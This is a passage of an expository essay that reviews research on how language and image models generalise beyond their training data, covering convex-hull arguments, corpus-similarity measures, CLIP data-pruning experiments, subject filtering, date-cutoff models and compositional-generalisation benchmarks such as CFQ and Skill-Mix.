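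### Inside or outside the convex hull

Once inputs are points in a space, it seems natural to ask whether a new point lies among the training points or beyond them. The convex hull of the points x₁ to x_N makes this exact. It is the set of all their weighted averages,

Hull(X) = {λ₁x₁ + … + λ_N x_N : every λᵢ ≥ 0 and the λᵢ sum to 1}.

In two dimensions, the convex hull of a dataset is the area inside a rubber band stretched around its points. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines interpolation as prediction inside the hull and extrapolation as prediction outside it. Many people had assumed that neural networks work well because they interpolate.

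In high dimensions, new points hardly ever fall inside the convex hull of the training data. A point lies outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training point in at least one direction, and with hundreds of dimensions there is nearly always such a direction. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of N others tends to 1 if N > 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. At d = 100, the threshold is about 11 trillion points.

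Real images behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues used a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, and represented each image by some of the 512 numbers the network computes for it. With 10 of those numbers, 90% of ImageNet's test images lay inside the hull of the training images. That share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30.

These are test images from the same source as the training images, and networks classify most of them correctly. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that high-dimensional data require extrapolation even when training and test data share a distribution. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that whether an input is inside the hull doesn't indicate how well a model will generalise. They tested only images, but text embeddings usually have hundreds or thousands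 of dimensions, so the trout sentence is probably outside the hull too, as are ordinary new sentences.

Even an input inside the hull can be unlike the training data. For example, the average of a training photo of a cat and one of a truck is inside by definition, but it looks like a double exposure. Testing whether an input is inside the hull also gives only a yes or a no, not a distance. *Over-parameterization* (2022) found that image classification requires extrapolation even in a 64-dimensional feature space, but described its extent as "significant yet limited". How far outside the hull an input lies could therefore still be useful, even when nearly every input is outside.

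### Word frequencies

A much cruder approach ignores word order and compares how often each word occurs. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution*, use the cross-entropy between the word frequencies of a benchmark, P_eval, and those of a pretraining corpus, P_pre:

H(P_eval, P_pre) = −Σ P_eval(w) log P_pre(w).

The sum runs over all words w and is low when the benchmark's frequent words are also frequent in the corpus. For a fixed benchmark, the cross-entropy differs from the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P_eval‖P_pre) only by a constant, so a lower value means the corpus's word frequencies are closer to the benchmark's.

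For a single sentence, the measure is the average of −log P_pre(w) over its words. Ignoring the full stop, "The trout left the frozen plumber under a spare library behind the key" gets the same score as the original.

Chung and Kim trained models with 0.4, 1.33 and 3.36 billion parameters on subsets of 8.5, 26 and 60 billion tokens. They drew the subsets from FineWeb-Edu, DCLM, C4 and, for the smallest models only, OpenWebText. They then tested the models on ten benchmarks without giving them any worked examples.

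Each corpus contained about 99.9% of the words in each benchmark, so coverage could not explain any differences in score, but the cross-entropies differed. The table gives the cross-entropy and then the score for models with 1.33 billion parameters, trained on 26 billion tokens. ARC Easy has school science questions, MMLU has exam questions in many subjects, and HellaSwag has everyday scenes for which the model picks the most likely continuation. BLiMP, which was not among the ten, tests grammar.

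| Benchmark | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | C4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC Easy | 11.19; 65.87% | 11.55; 63.17% | 11.65; 54.55% |
| MMLU | 11.36; 25.89% | 11.41; 24.96% | 11.52; 23.39% |
| HellaSwag | 11.20; 40.21% | 11.06; 40.75% | 11.04; 41.29% |
| BLiMP | 12.87; 80.89% | 12.42; 61.01% | 12.66; 80.48% |

On ARC Easy, the corpus with the lowest cross-entropy gives the best score and the one with the highest gives the worst. The same is true on HellaSwag, where the order of the corpora is reversed. The reversal rules out the explanation that FineWeb-Edu is simply a better corpus for everything.

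For the 3.36-billion-parameter models, ranking the corpora by closeness gives the same order as ranking them by score on all ten benchmarks. The ten matches aren't independent, because the benchmarks fall into three groups: FineWeb-Edu is closest and best on five, DCLM on three, and C4 on two. Chance in the choice of training text doesn't explain the pattern. When Chung and Kim trained the smallest models on five different samples from each of the three main corpora, the standard deviation of ARC Easy scores within a corpus was less than a point, while the corpus averages were at least four points apart.

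Increasing the training text from 8.5 to 26 billion tokens left the cross-entropies almost unchanged but raised the smallest models' ARC Easy scores by about five points for each corpus. Chung and Kim attribute the gain to the models seeing each word more often. That may be right, but the models also saw more facts and sentences, which could explain the gain too.

They infer that many standard benchmarks are "only weakly out-of-distribution" relative to the training corpora. I don't think their results establish this.

 

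A ranking of corpora shows which one is closest to a benchmark, but not whether it is close. Even if a benchmark were far from all three corpora, the least distant one could still give the best score. The 99.9% coverage is evidence of closeness on an absolute scale, but almost any ordinary English text, including the trout sentence, would reach it.

The corpora also differ in much more than word frequencies. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages selected for their educational value, so it probably contains more school science and more of its vocabulary. Word frequencies may only reflect which topics a corpus covers. To separate the effect of word frequencies from that of the facts, someone would have to change one and keep the other the same.

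The MMLU scores carry little information because all the models scored between about 23% and 26%, and guessing among the four options gives 25%. The models are also small, and the largest training set has about a hundredth of the tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining mix. A larger model trained on far more text might depend less on the match in vocabulary.

Chung and Kim report several exceptions. On BLiMP, DCLM has the lowest cross-entropy and by far the lowest score. MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, and tests in seven languages other than English show no clear pattern. They also warn against comparing cross-entropies between benchmarks. ARC Challenge is harder than ARC Easy, yet its cross-entropy is slightly lower for each corpus.

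### Comparing corpora and comparing inputs

That warning matters to anyone who wants to know which inputs a single finished model will get wrong. Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) tested this in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance* by keeping the model and its corpus fixed and comparing different tasks and inputs.

Yauney and colleagues began with a case where similarity did predict performance. They tested how well Pythia-6.9B, a model trained on the mostly English Pile, could identify which Stack Exchange forum a post came from. It did best in English, whose token frequencies were by far the closest to the Pile's, and worse on translations into six other languages. Scores also tended to fall gradually as the researchers translated more of each post. But the measure could not make fine distinctions among the languages far from the Pile, which may be why Chung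 and Kim found no trend when they left English out.

The relationship between similarity and performance disappeared when the tasks differed. Yauney and colleagues tested six measures of similarity on the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench Lite, which range from logic puzzles to guessing a film from emoji. The measures were based on pairs of tokens, embeddings and the probabilities a model assigns to the text. None of the 30 correlations with performance was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

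This does not show that there is no relationship, because with so few tasks a real correlation could easily miss the corrected significance threshold. The strongest correlation observed, between token-pair divergence and the scores of Flan-T5 XL, was −0.67 and had the expected sign. Yauney and colleagues add that all the tasks may be so similar to the corpora that the remaining differences hardly matter, and that they tested no model with more than 7 billion parameters.

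They also compared single inputs within each task, since some tasks are harder than others. The inputs that Pythia answered correctly were not consistently closer, by embedding, to any document in the Pile than those it got wrong. The same was true of a T5 model they fine-tuned on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, even when they measured closeness to the fine-tuning data.

Across the BIG-bench Lite tasks, Yauney and colleagues also found no significant correlations between their different measures of a task's similarity to a corpus, for either of two corpora. A task that is close to the corpus by one measure may well be far from it by another, so a claim that a task is "similar to the training data" is hard to interpret unless we know which measure was used.

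Their clearest counterexample uses the Stack Exchange posts again, but they asked whether each post was written before or after noon rather than which forum it came from. The posts were nearly as similar to the Pile as before, but accuracy fell to chance. As with the swapped shelter wings, no measure based only on the post could have predicted the drop.

Concept counts may work better than measures of overall similarity. A concept count is the number of times a corpus mentions a given person, object or number, or the number of documents that mention it. Yauney and colleagues cite work by Razeghi and colleagues (2022) and Kandpal and colleagues (2023), who found that models answer questions correctly more often when the numbers or entities involved are frequent in the pretraining data. This makes sense for factual questions, since a model can only recall a fact about a person if it has learned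 it.

It is less clear what to count for the trout sentence. Keys, trout and libraries are all common, but keys under trout are very rare. Yet a model can say where the key is without having stored any fact about keys and trout, because the answer is in the sentence. These findings are also correlations, and famous people differ from obscure ones in other ways besides how often a corpus mentions them.

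Yauney and colleagues suggested testing for cause and effect by building corpora that are deliberately more or less similar to a task. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes such an experiment with over 500 models. Choosing pretraining documents for their similarity to benchmark examples improved performance on nine of ten tasks, and models trained on an established corpus, DCLM-Baseline, needed about 2.1 times as much computation to match these results. When the researchers matched documents to a varied set of other benchmarks instead, the models still did at least as well as the baselines on the original ones, so part of the benefit may come from choosing generally useful documents.

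The two sets of results are compatible. Training on text that resembles a benchmark tends to raise the average score on it, which helps when choosing a corpus. Someone who already has a model needs to know which inputs it will get wrong, and similarity to the corpus did not predict this in the tests by Yauney and colleagues.

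## Removing similar data and retraining

Researchers can remove the training examples that are close to the test data, retrain the model from scratch and repeat the test. This shows how the model would have done without those examples, which a correlation between closeness and accuracy cannot show. Two experiments of this kind used CLIP.

CLIP learns from web images and their captions. One network turns an image into an embedding, another does the same for text, and training pulls the embeddings of an image and its caption together. To classify an image, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a violin", and CLIP picks the caption whose embedding is closest to the image's. It can therefore be tested on ImageNet without training on ImageNet's labelled photographs.

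Researchers built some of those tests to be OOD for models trained on ImageNet, which consists almost entirely of photographs. ImageNet-Sketch contains about 51,000 sketches of ImageNet's classes, and ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons and other renditions. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) report in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* that a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet correctly classifies 77% of ordinary ImageNet test photographs but only 28% of the sketches. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, correctly classifies 63% of the photographs and 49% of the sketches.

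CLIP looks far more robust than an ImageNet-trained ResNet when both are tested on ImageNet-Sketch, but CLIP was trained on images from the web, which include many sketches. LAION-400M, a dataset of web images, contains near-copies of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training photographs contain near-copies of only 0.04%. ImageNet-Sketch may therefore be out-of-distribution for the ResNet but not for CLIP.

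### Removing the closest images

Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured how close each test image is to a training set by its cosine similarity to the nearest training image, using embeddings from an existing CLIP model. CLIP correctly classified about 35% of the sketches that had no close counterpart in LAION, and up to 69% of those with duplicates there. This doesn't show that the duplicates helped, because a sketch with many near-copies online probably shows a common object drawn in a typical way, which would be easy to recognise anyway.

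They therefore retrained CLIP on subsets of a de-duplicated version of LAION with 200 million images. Removing the images most similar to the sketches lowered accuracy on sketches much faster than removing images at random. Removing the least similar half raised it slightly, from 48.6% to 50.2%. So similar images help, but these cuts were too large to show whether the very closest ones explain CLIP's advantage over models trained on ImageNet.

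They pruned LAION until it was no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is. For example, if the ImageNet photograph most similar to a violin sketch had a cosine similarity of 0.6 to it, they would delete every LAION image with a similarity above 0.6 to that sketch. They did the same for every other sketch, each with its own cutoff, and called the full set of cutoffs the "similarity gap". They also added ImageNet's training images to LAION, so that each sketch's nearest neighbour was equally close in both datasets.

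Filtering out images similar to ImageNet-Sketch removed 8.3 million of about 201 million training images. Retraining without them lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.21% to 44.78%. The same procedure for ImageNet-R removed 5.7 million images and lowered accuracy on that test from 72.9% to 69.5%.

Among models trained on ImageNet, those that do better on ordinary test photographs also tend to do better on sketches. The retrained CLIP scored 68.34% on the photographs. An ImageNet model with that score would be expected to get about 14% on the sketches, so CLIP kept a lead of some 30 points after the closest matches were removed from its training data.

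Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that high similarity cannot be the main explanation and that CLIP learns more general features from large and varied data. But the pruning equalised only the distance to the nearest image, not the number of images nearby. According to their appendix, the pruned LAION still had 8.9 million images with at least 90% of the maximum similarity to ImageNet-Sketch that the pruning allowed, while ImageNet had about 131,000. They also said that they were not measuring true OOD performance, because that would require removing every sketch, and it was unclear what counts as a sketch (whether a tattoo does, for example).

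### Removing a whole style

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2024) drew that boundary by texture. It classified images as natural if they kept fine-grained texture, as photographs do, and as renditions if their textures were flat or simplified, as in most sketches, paintings and graphics. It classified images with elements of both, or neither, as ambiguous, including tattoos with a lot of skin visible.

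They labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand and used 13,000 of them to train domain classifiers, which sort images by style rather than by what they show. They chose one classifier for natural images and another for renditions, and set each threshold so that 98% of the validation images it accepted were of the right type. Thresholds this strict miss many suitable images, and the natural-image classifier found only 41% of the natural images in the validation set. But LAION is so large that this still left 57 million images for one dataset, LAION-Natural, and 16 million for another, LAION-Rendition. They also used the classifiers to clean the test sets, since several of the rendition tests contained photographs.

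The classifiers detected at least 11 million renditions in the data left by the earlier similarity-gap pruning. That pruning had dealt with sample contamination, where the training data contain copies or near-copies of test items. It had left most of the domain contamination, where the training data contain other items of the same kind or style.

They then trained CLIP on LAION-Natural and compared it with CLIP trained on an equally large random sample of LAION. The LAION-Natural model did about as well or better on the cleaned photograph tests, but on most of the rendition tests its accuracy was only about 40% of the other model's. This ratio changed little as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images.

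The drop could have come from something else the filtering removed, such as the ambiguous images. To check this, they replaced some of the photographs in LAION-Natural with images from LAION-Rendition. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests.

| Training set (57 million images each) | Photograph tests | Rendition tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
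| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Adding renditions was enough to restore the accuracy, and it lowered accuracy on photographs by about a point. Training on the random sample gave almost the same accuracy on renditions, even though clear renditions made up only an estimated 8–14% of that sample.

They also varied the proportions of photographs and renditions. With the total size fixed, the best balance between the two kinds of test came at one to three photographs per rendition, according to the main text, but a figure caption reverses the ratio. When they added renditions to a fixed set of photographs, models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy. CLIP does learn something about drawings from photographs, but much less efficiently than it does from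 drawings.

The abstract says that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". That seems too strong, because the model trained on photographs scored 17.8% on the rendition tests, which have between 200 and about 1,000 classes, so guessing would give at most 0.5%. Some of that score may come from renditions that the classifier missed, since even a 1% error rate would leave over half a million wrongly labelled images in LAION-Natural. It is unclear how much of the 17.8% would remain with a perfect filter.

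Mayilvahanan and colleagues present their result as a direct challenge to the earlier one, but the two sets of measurements are compatible. After the first pruning, CLIP had lost the closest matches to the violin sketch but could still learn from rougher drawings of violins, and from sketches of cellos and dogs. LAION-Natural contains hardly any drawings at all. The first experiment shows that CLIP doesn't need near-copies of the test images, while the second shows that it does need plenty of images in the same style. (Whether sketches of other things plus photographs of violins would be enough is a question about combinations, which neither experiment settles.)

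This also limits what the usual contamination checks for language models can show. Searching the corpus for a test question's text can rule out sample contamination, but the corpus may still contain thousands of other questions of the same kind.

### Leaving a subject out of a language model

Researchers have applied the same design to text, mainly to test whether filtering can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents about biology relevant to biological weapons. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

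The researchers tested the models with four-option questions on the missing subject. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of these questions right, so they also used a harder version, in which the model never sees the options together and they score the probability it assigns to each one. The filtered models performed at about chance on this version. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology.

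The filtered models could still answer questions about the subject when the prompt supplied the facts. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. The filtered and unfiltered models both answered well when given the relevant abstract.

A question with its abstract is at least as far in topic from the filtered corpus as the question alone, so if distance from the training data had caused the errors, adding the abstract shouldn't have helped. The model lacked the facts, and it could get them from the prompt because it had learned to read scientific English from other documents. CLIP's failure on drawings is different, because CLIP is given the drawing and still cannot recognise the object.

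Larger models might make up for a missing subject by reasoning from related ones. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, trained on data that excluded medicine but kept related subjects such as biology. They compared document filtering, which drops whole documents that a classifier labels medical, with token filtering, which removes only the medical words and passages within documents.

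They expressed the damage as a loss of computing power, by estimating how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as each filtered model. At the largest size, the unfiltered model would need about a thirtieth of the filtered model's computation with document filtering, and less than a seven-thousandth with token filtering. The 1.8-billion-parameter filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but did not get noticeably worse at other subjects.

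The damage from filtering grew with model size. Filtered models improved at medicine as they got larger, but more slowly than unfiltered ones. If larger models could fill the gap from biology and general knowledge, the damage should have shrunk. These models are small, though, and the results don't show whether a much larger one could work out some of the missing medicine by reasoning.

The large difference between the two methods suggests that a model can learn a lot about a subject from scattered fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in the English documents it was trained on. A corpus with no documents about a subject can therefore still contain traces of it.

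### Leaving out everything after a given year

Limiting training data to text from before a cutoff date removes many subjects at once. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation, but on web text.

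The older model did worse than its twin on tests of knowledge. When Levine and colleagues removed the questions that would have made no sense in 1930, the gap shrank by about half. The two models did similarly well on language understanding and numeracy. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) also reports reasonable language understanding from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a much smaller corpus of 54 billion tokens.

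Part of the remaining gap may come from errors made by the software that transcribed the old books and newspapers from scans, rather than from the date of the texts. In a separate experiment, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on such transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. The researchers also suspect that the old corpus covers a different mix of subjects.

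The most interesting test was Python programming, because Python did not exist in 1930. The researchers gave pairs of old and modern models of various sizes Python problems, with other functions in the prompt as examples, and counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. The old models did far worse than the modern ones, but they solved a few problems, and the larger ones solved slightly more. Every correct answer was either a simple one-line program or a small change to an example. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

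The model did generalise to a kind of text it had almost certainly never seen, but only to a limited extent. Poor transcription is unlikely to explain most of the difference, since the older model did about as well as the modern ones on language and numeracy. The modern models had also learned from web data that include code.

A cutoff date is also hard to enforce. Modern introductions and footnotes appear in old books, and some documents carry the wrong date. Despite a filter for anachronisms, the 13-billion-parameter model correctly stated some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Treating its correct statements about later events as predictions is therefore risky. This leakage probably matters less for the programming test, because the training data is much more likely to contain a stray footnote about the war than a Python program.

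### From CLIP to frontier language models

None of these experiments retrained a frontier model, so any conclusion about frontier models is an extrapolation. Retraining one would require a full and very expensive pretraining run for every domain removed. O'Brien and colleagues used 550 billion tokens, less than a tenth of Olmo 3's pretraining mix.

There is some evidence that the importance of training data carries over from CLIP to language models. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, analysed over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved at different points in training. They plotted each checkpoint's loss on general text, L_x, against its loss on benchmark answers, L_y, and found that the points roughly follow a curve,

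L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y,

where E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that a model can reach with that training corpus, and K and κ are constants fitted to the data.

Changing the corpus moved the curve substantially, while changing the model's size, adjusting the optimiser's settings or replacing a transformer with Mamba, a quite different architecture, hardly moved it. A larger model trained on the same data therefore tends to move further along the same curve. Fang and colleagues (2022) had earlier found something similar for CLIP, whose robustness depended mainly on its training data.

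These results also bear on whether models with equal test loss behave alike on other data. Models trained on the same corpus to a similar loss had closely matched losses on the benchmarks. But the benchmarks were ordinary ones such as HellaSwag and MMLU, so they can't show how models behave on inputs from a domain missing from the corpus.

The exact size of CLIP's drop probably doesn't carry over to language models. The factor of 0.4 comes from one division between styles, and from a model that must name an object without further help. A language model can use facts and examples in its prompt, and the results with abstracts suggest that this can make up for much of what pretraining left out. Text is also harder to divide cleanly than photographs and drawings, as the French phrases and the anachronisms show.

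Post-training might also change these results. The 6.9-billion-parameter models had no instruction training, and none of these experiments tested the long reinforcement learning that developers now use to improve reasoning. That training might help a model work out answers about a subject removed from its training data, or it might reward skills that depend on already knowing the subject.

In practice, the material most like a removed domain is material the developers never had, such as a company's private documents or reports of events after the last crawl. The filtering results suggest that a frontier model will lack the facts in a private engineering manual but will answer many questions about it correctly once the relevant pages are in the prompt. A manual in a notation the model has never seen would be harder, and closer to what happened with CLIP and drawings.

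## New combinations of familiar parts

If a model is trained only on photographs of violins and sketches of dogs, a sketch of a violin has compositional novelty, meaning that the training data contain its parts but not their combination. A sentence about a spare key under a frozen trout is another example. Web corpora contain nearly every part that people are likely to use, so much of what is still new to a large model is probably new in this way.

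### Same parts, different combinations

A test of new combinations needs parts that are equally familiar in training and in testing. Otherwise, a wrong answer could be due to an unfamiliar part. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, call the parts atoms and the combinations compounds. They compare the training set with the test set using the Chernoff coefficient, which measures how much two distributions P and Q overlap:

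C_α(P‖Q) = Σ p_k^α · q_k^(1−α).

Here p_k and q_k are the shares of item k in the training and test sets. The coefficient is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they share no items. Atom divergence is 1 − C_0.5 computed on the atoms, and compound divergence is 1 − C_0.1 computed on the compounds. A good test has low atom divergence and high compound divergence.

Suppose the training set is half photographs of violins and half sketches of dogs, while the test set is half sketches of violins and half photographs of dogs. Violins, dogs, photographs and sketches each make up a quarter of the atoms in both sets, so the atom divergence is 0. The sets share no compounds, so the compound divergence is 1.

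Now let the training set contain a few of the missing compounds. It is 45% photographs of violins, 45% sketches of dogs, 5% sketches of violins and 5% photographs of dogs, and the test set has these proportions reversed. The atom divergence is still 0. The coefficient for the compounds is

2 × (0.45^0.1 × 0.05^0.9 + 0.05^0.1 × 0.45^0.9) ≈ 0.85,

so the compound divergence drops from 1 to 0.15. With an exponent of 0.5, it would have dropped only to 0.40. Keysers and colleagues chose the small exponent because they cared more about whether a compound occurs in training at all than about how often it does.

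They applied the measure to CFQ, a set of 239,357 questions that a program generated from 443 rules. One question asks which costume designer of *E.T.* married the cinematographer of *Mannequin*. The model has to translate each question into a database query. The atoms are the rules, and the compounds are groups of rules that the program applied together.

Keysers and colleagues trained three kinds of neural network from scratch on about 96,000 questions. Accuracy was 97–99% with a random split between training and test questions. It fell to 15–19% with splits that made compound divergence as large as possible (about 0.7) while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. Across many splits, compound divergence explained 81–88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length explained 11–22%. The most common mistake was to leave out part of the question, such as one verb in a list.

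These were small networks with no pretraining. The measure also depends on a record of the rules behind every example, which nobody has for a web corpus. And because it compares two datasets, we can't use it to determine whether a single prompt is new.

### Counting the combinations

Researchers can show that a combination is probably new without searching the corpus. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) points out that combinations of skills quickly outnumber the texts in any corpus. Suppose there are 1,000 skills, such as using a metaphor or resolving a pronoun. They form about 4.1 × 10¹⁰ sets of four and 8.3 × 10¹² sets of five. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the size of the one used to train the first Apertus models, contains 1.5 × 10¹¹ passages of 100 tokens, far fewer than the number of sets of five.

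If each passage uses five skills, the corpus can cover at most 2% of the sets of five. A model that does well on randomly chosen sets of five must therefore be doing something other than recalling the combination. The argument does not work for sets of four, because the corpus has more than three passages per set.

The 2% figure also depends on how many skills a passage uses. A passage with eight skills contains 56 different sets of five, which would give the corpus enough room for every set. Real text would still miss many of them, since writers often reuse the same combinations. The figure is only rough, because nobody knows how many skills there are or where one ends and the next begins.

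Arora and Goyal also offer a theory of how a model could become good at combinations it has not seen. They assume that each text requires k skills drawn at random, and that a model's mistakes on simple comprehension questions track its avoidable loss, the part of its loss above the best possible. They show that halving the avoidable loss lets them guarantee the same competence on pairs of skills as they could previously guarantee on single skills.

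By the paper's estimate, halving the avoidable loss takes about a tenfold increase in scale. The proof then joins texts in pairs. A joined text counts as wrong if either half is wrong, which roughly doubles the error rate and cancels the improvement from scale. If each text uses k random skills, a joined text uses 2k, which can be treated as k random pairs, so the calculation for single skills also applies to pairs.

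In this theory, the test texts come from the same random process as the training texts. A combination of five skills that is absent from the corpus is still in-distribution relative to that process. Arora and Goyal say that their notion of competence does not cover out-of-distribution generalisation. Keysers and colleagues, by contrast, made splits in which they deliberately kept certain compounds out of training. A model could do well on random unseen combinations and still fail when a whole type of combination is missing from training.

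Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) turned the counting argument into a test in *Skill-Mix*. They draw k skills at random from a list of 101 and a topic from a list of 100, then ask a model for a short text on that topic using all k skills. For example, one task is to write two sentences about sewing that contain a metaphor, a red herring and a modus ponens (an argument of the form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q"). The score is the share of tasks on which at least one of three answers gets full marks. The stricter version leaves out the 17 most common skills and gives no credit for any skill the answer names. GPT-4 assigned the grades below.

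| Skills to combine | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-4, stricter version | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | not tested |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28% | 2% | 0% | not tested | not tested |

A list of 101 skills has only 79 million sets of five, so a large corpus could easily contain them all. Yu and colleagues therefore rely on how rare the skills and topics are. If a skill occurs with average frequency p_s, a topic occurs with frequency p_t, and the corpus has L sentences, then a given combination of k skills and a topic should occur about

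p_s^k · p_t · L

times. They estimate that p_s is at most 0.0144, p_t at most 0.0022 and L at most 5 × 10¹⁰ for RedPajama, a public web corpus. This gives 0.07 for five skills and 0.001 for six, so at most 7% of the five-skill combinations should be in the corpus. GPT-4 succeeded on 12%. Even if it succeeded on every combination in the corpus, more than a third of its successes would be on combinations that are not there.

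The formula assumes that skills occur independently, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs. A courtroom speech, for example, might well contain a red herring, a metaphor and a modus ponens together. If five-skill combinations were only twice as common as the formula predicts, the limit would rise to 14% and the result for five skills would no longer show anything. The result for six skills is safer, since those combinations would have to be about 80 times as common as predicted to undermine it.

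The scores also rest on few successes. Yu and colleagues started with 100 combinations for each number of skills. If they got the stricter scores by dropping every combination with a common skill, about 40 would remain for five skills and about 30 for six. GPT-4's scores would then represent about five successes with five skills and two or three with six. They also had to use RedPajama as a substitute for GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI has not released. GPT-4 seems likely to have combined skills in new ways, but the test is weaker evidence of this than the huge numbers in the counting argument make it seem.

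### Why novelty scores struggle with combinations

A score based on word frequencies can't detect a new combination. In the first violin example, the atoms have the same frequencies in both sets, so any score computed from those frequencies has the same average for both. Scores based on long exact sequences flag nearly all new writing, including sentences that are easy for the model.

We could build a score between these extremes by listing the skills in a prompt and checking whether the corpus contains each small group of them. With 1,000 skills there are 499,500 pairs, and a corpus with 1.5 × 10¹¹ passages will contain almost all of them but few of the sets of five. A score based on pairs would therefore accept nearly every prompt, while one based on sets of five would reject nearly every prompt that uses five or more skills. A group size between these might separate prompts, but the result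 would depend on how finely we divided the skills.

We also can't tell whether a model will get a combination wrong just from its absence in the training data. How often the parts appear there may be a better predictor. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) reports this link for CLIP. If the same is true of other models, a prompt that combines two common things may be fairly safe even if nobody has combined them before, and it would make sense to worry more about combinations that include a rare part.

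### Learning from a few combinations

Early work found that language models struggled with tasks that combine many steps. Dziri and colleagues (2023), cited in *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), studied tasks such as multiplying integers. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same work as showing that transformers can perform worse as the graph of steps becomes more complex.

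A fall like this can happen without any novelty. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time, with independent errors, will finish a 30-step problem correctly only 55% of the time. To isolate the effect of novelty, an experiment should keep the number of steps the same and change only the combination.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested new combinations of familiar parts on models they trained from scratch, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. They studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. The tasks applied two operations to strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA.

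Zhao and colleagues trained models on three of the four possible two-step sequences of two operations and tested them on the fourth, which was to move the first letter to the end twice. The models got 100% of answers right on the sequences they had trained on. On the new one, they always wrote the correct intermediate steps but got only 0.01% of final answers right. The researchers think the models fell back on the most similar sequence from training.

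They also trained models on the two different operations in one order and tested them on the reverse order. This time every final answer was right, but the written steps were always wrong. The two operations give the same result in either order, so the models could follow the order they were trained on and still get the right answer. Checking only final answers would have made the generalisation look perfect.

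Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a theorem,

test loss ≤ training loss + 2B · TV + a small term,

where B is the largest possible loss and TV is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is 1 if they do not overlap. But when every test combination is new, TV is 1 and the right side is at least 2B, which is twice the largest loss the model could have. The theorem therefore allows any result on new combinations, including perfect accuracy.

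The experiment itself is more convincing, but it put very little pressure on the models to learn reusable operations. With only three sequences to learn, a model can learn each as a separate procedure. A web corpus contains the same operation in a huge number of settings, and learning each one separately would be a poor way to predict the text. The models also quickly learned the missing sequence when the researchers fine-tuned them on data of which only about 0.015% was the unseen kind.

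Zhao and colleagues found similar patterns when they fine-tuned two pretrained models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, on the same kind of task, so pretraining does not automatically fix the problem. But they chose tasks that these models had answered at random before fine-tuning, so the models also had to learn the operations themselves during fine-tuning, again from a few combinations.

### Practising parts and practising combinations

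Researchers can use reinforcement learning to improve a pretrained model on separate skills, then check whether it can combine them. Sun and colleagues did this with *OMEGA*, a benchmark that generates mathematics problems from 40 templates. For each pair of skills, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on problems that need one skill or the other, then tested it on problems that need both.

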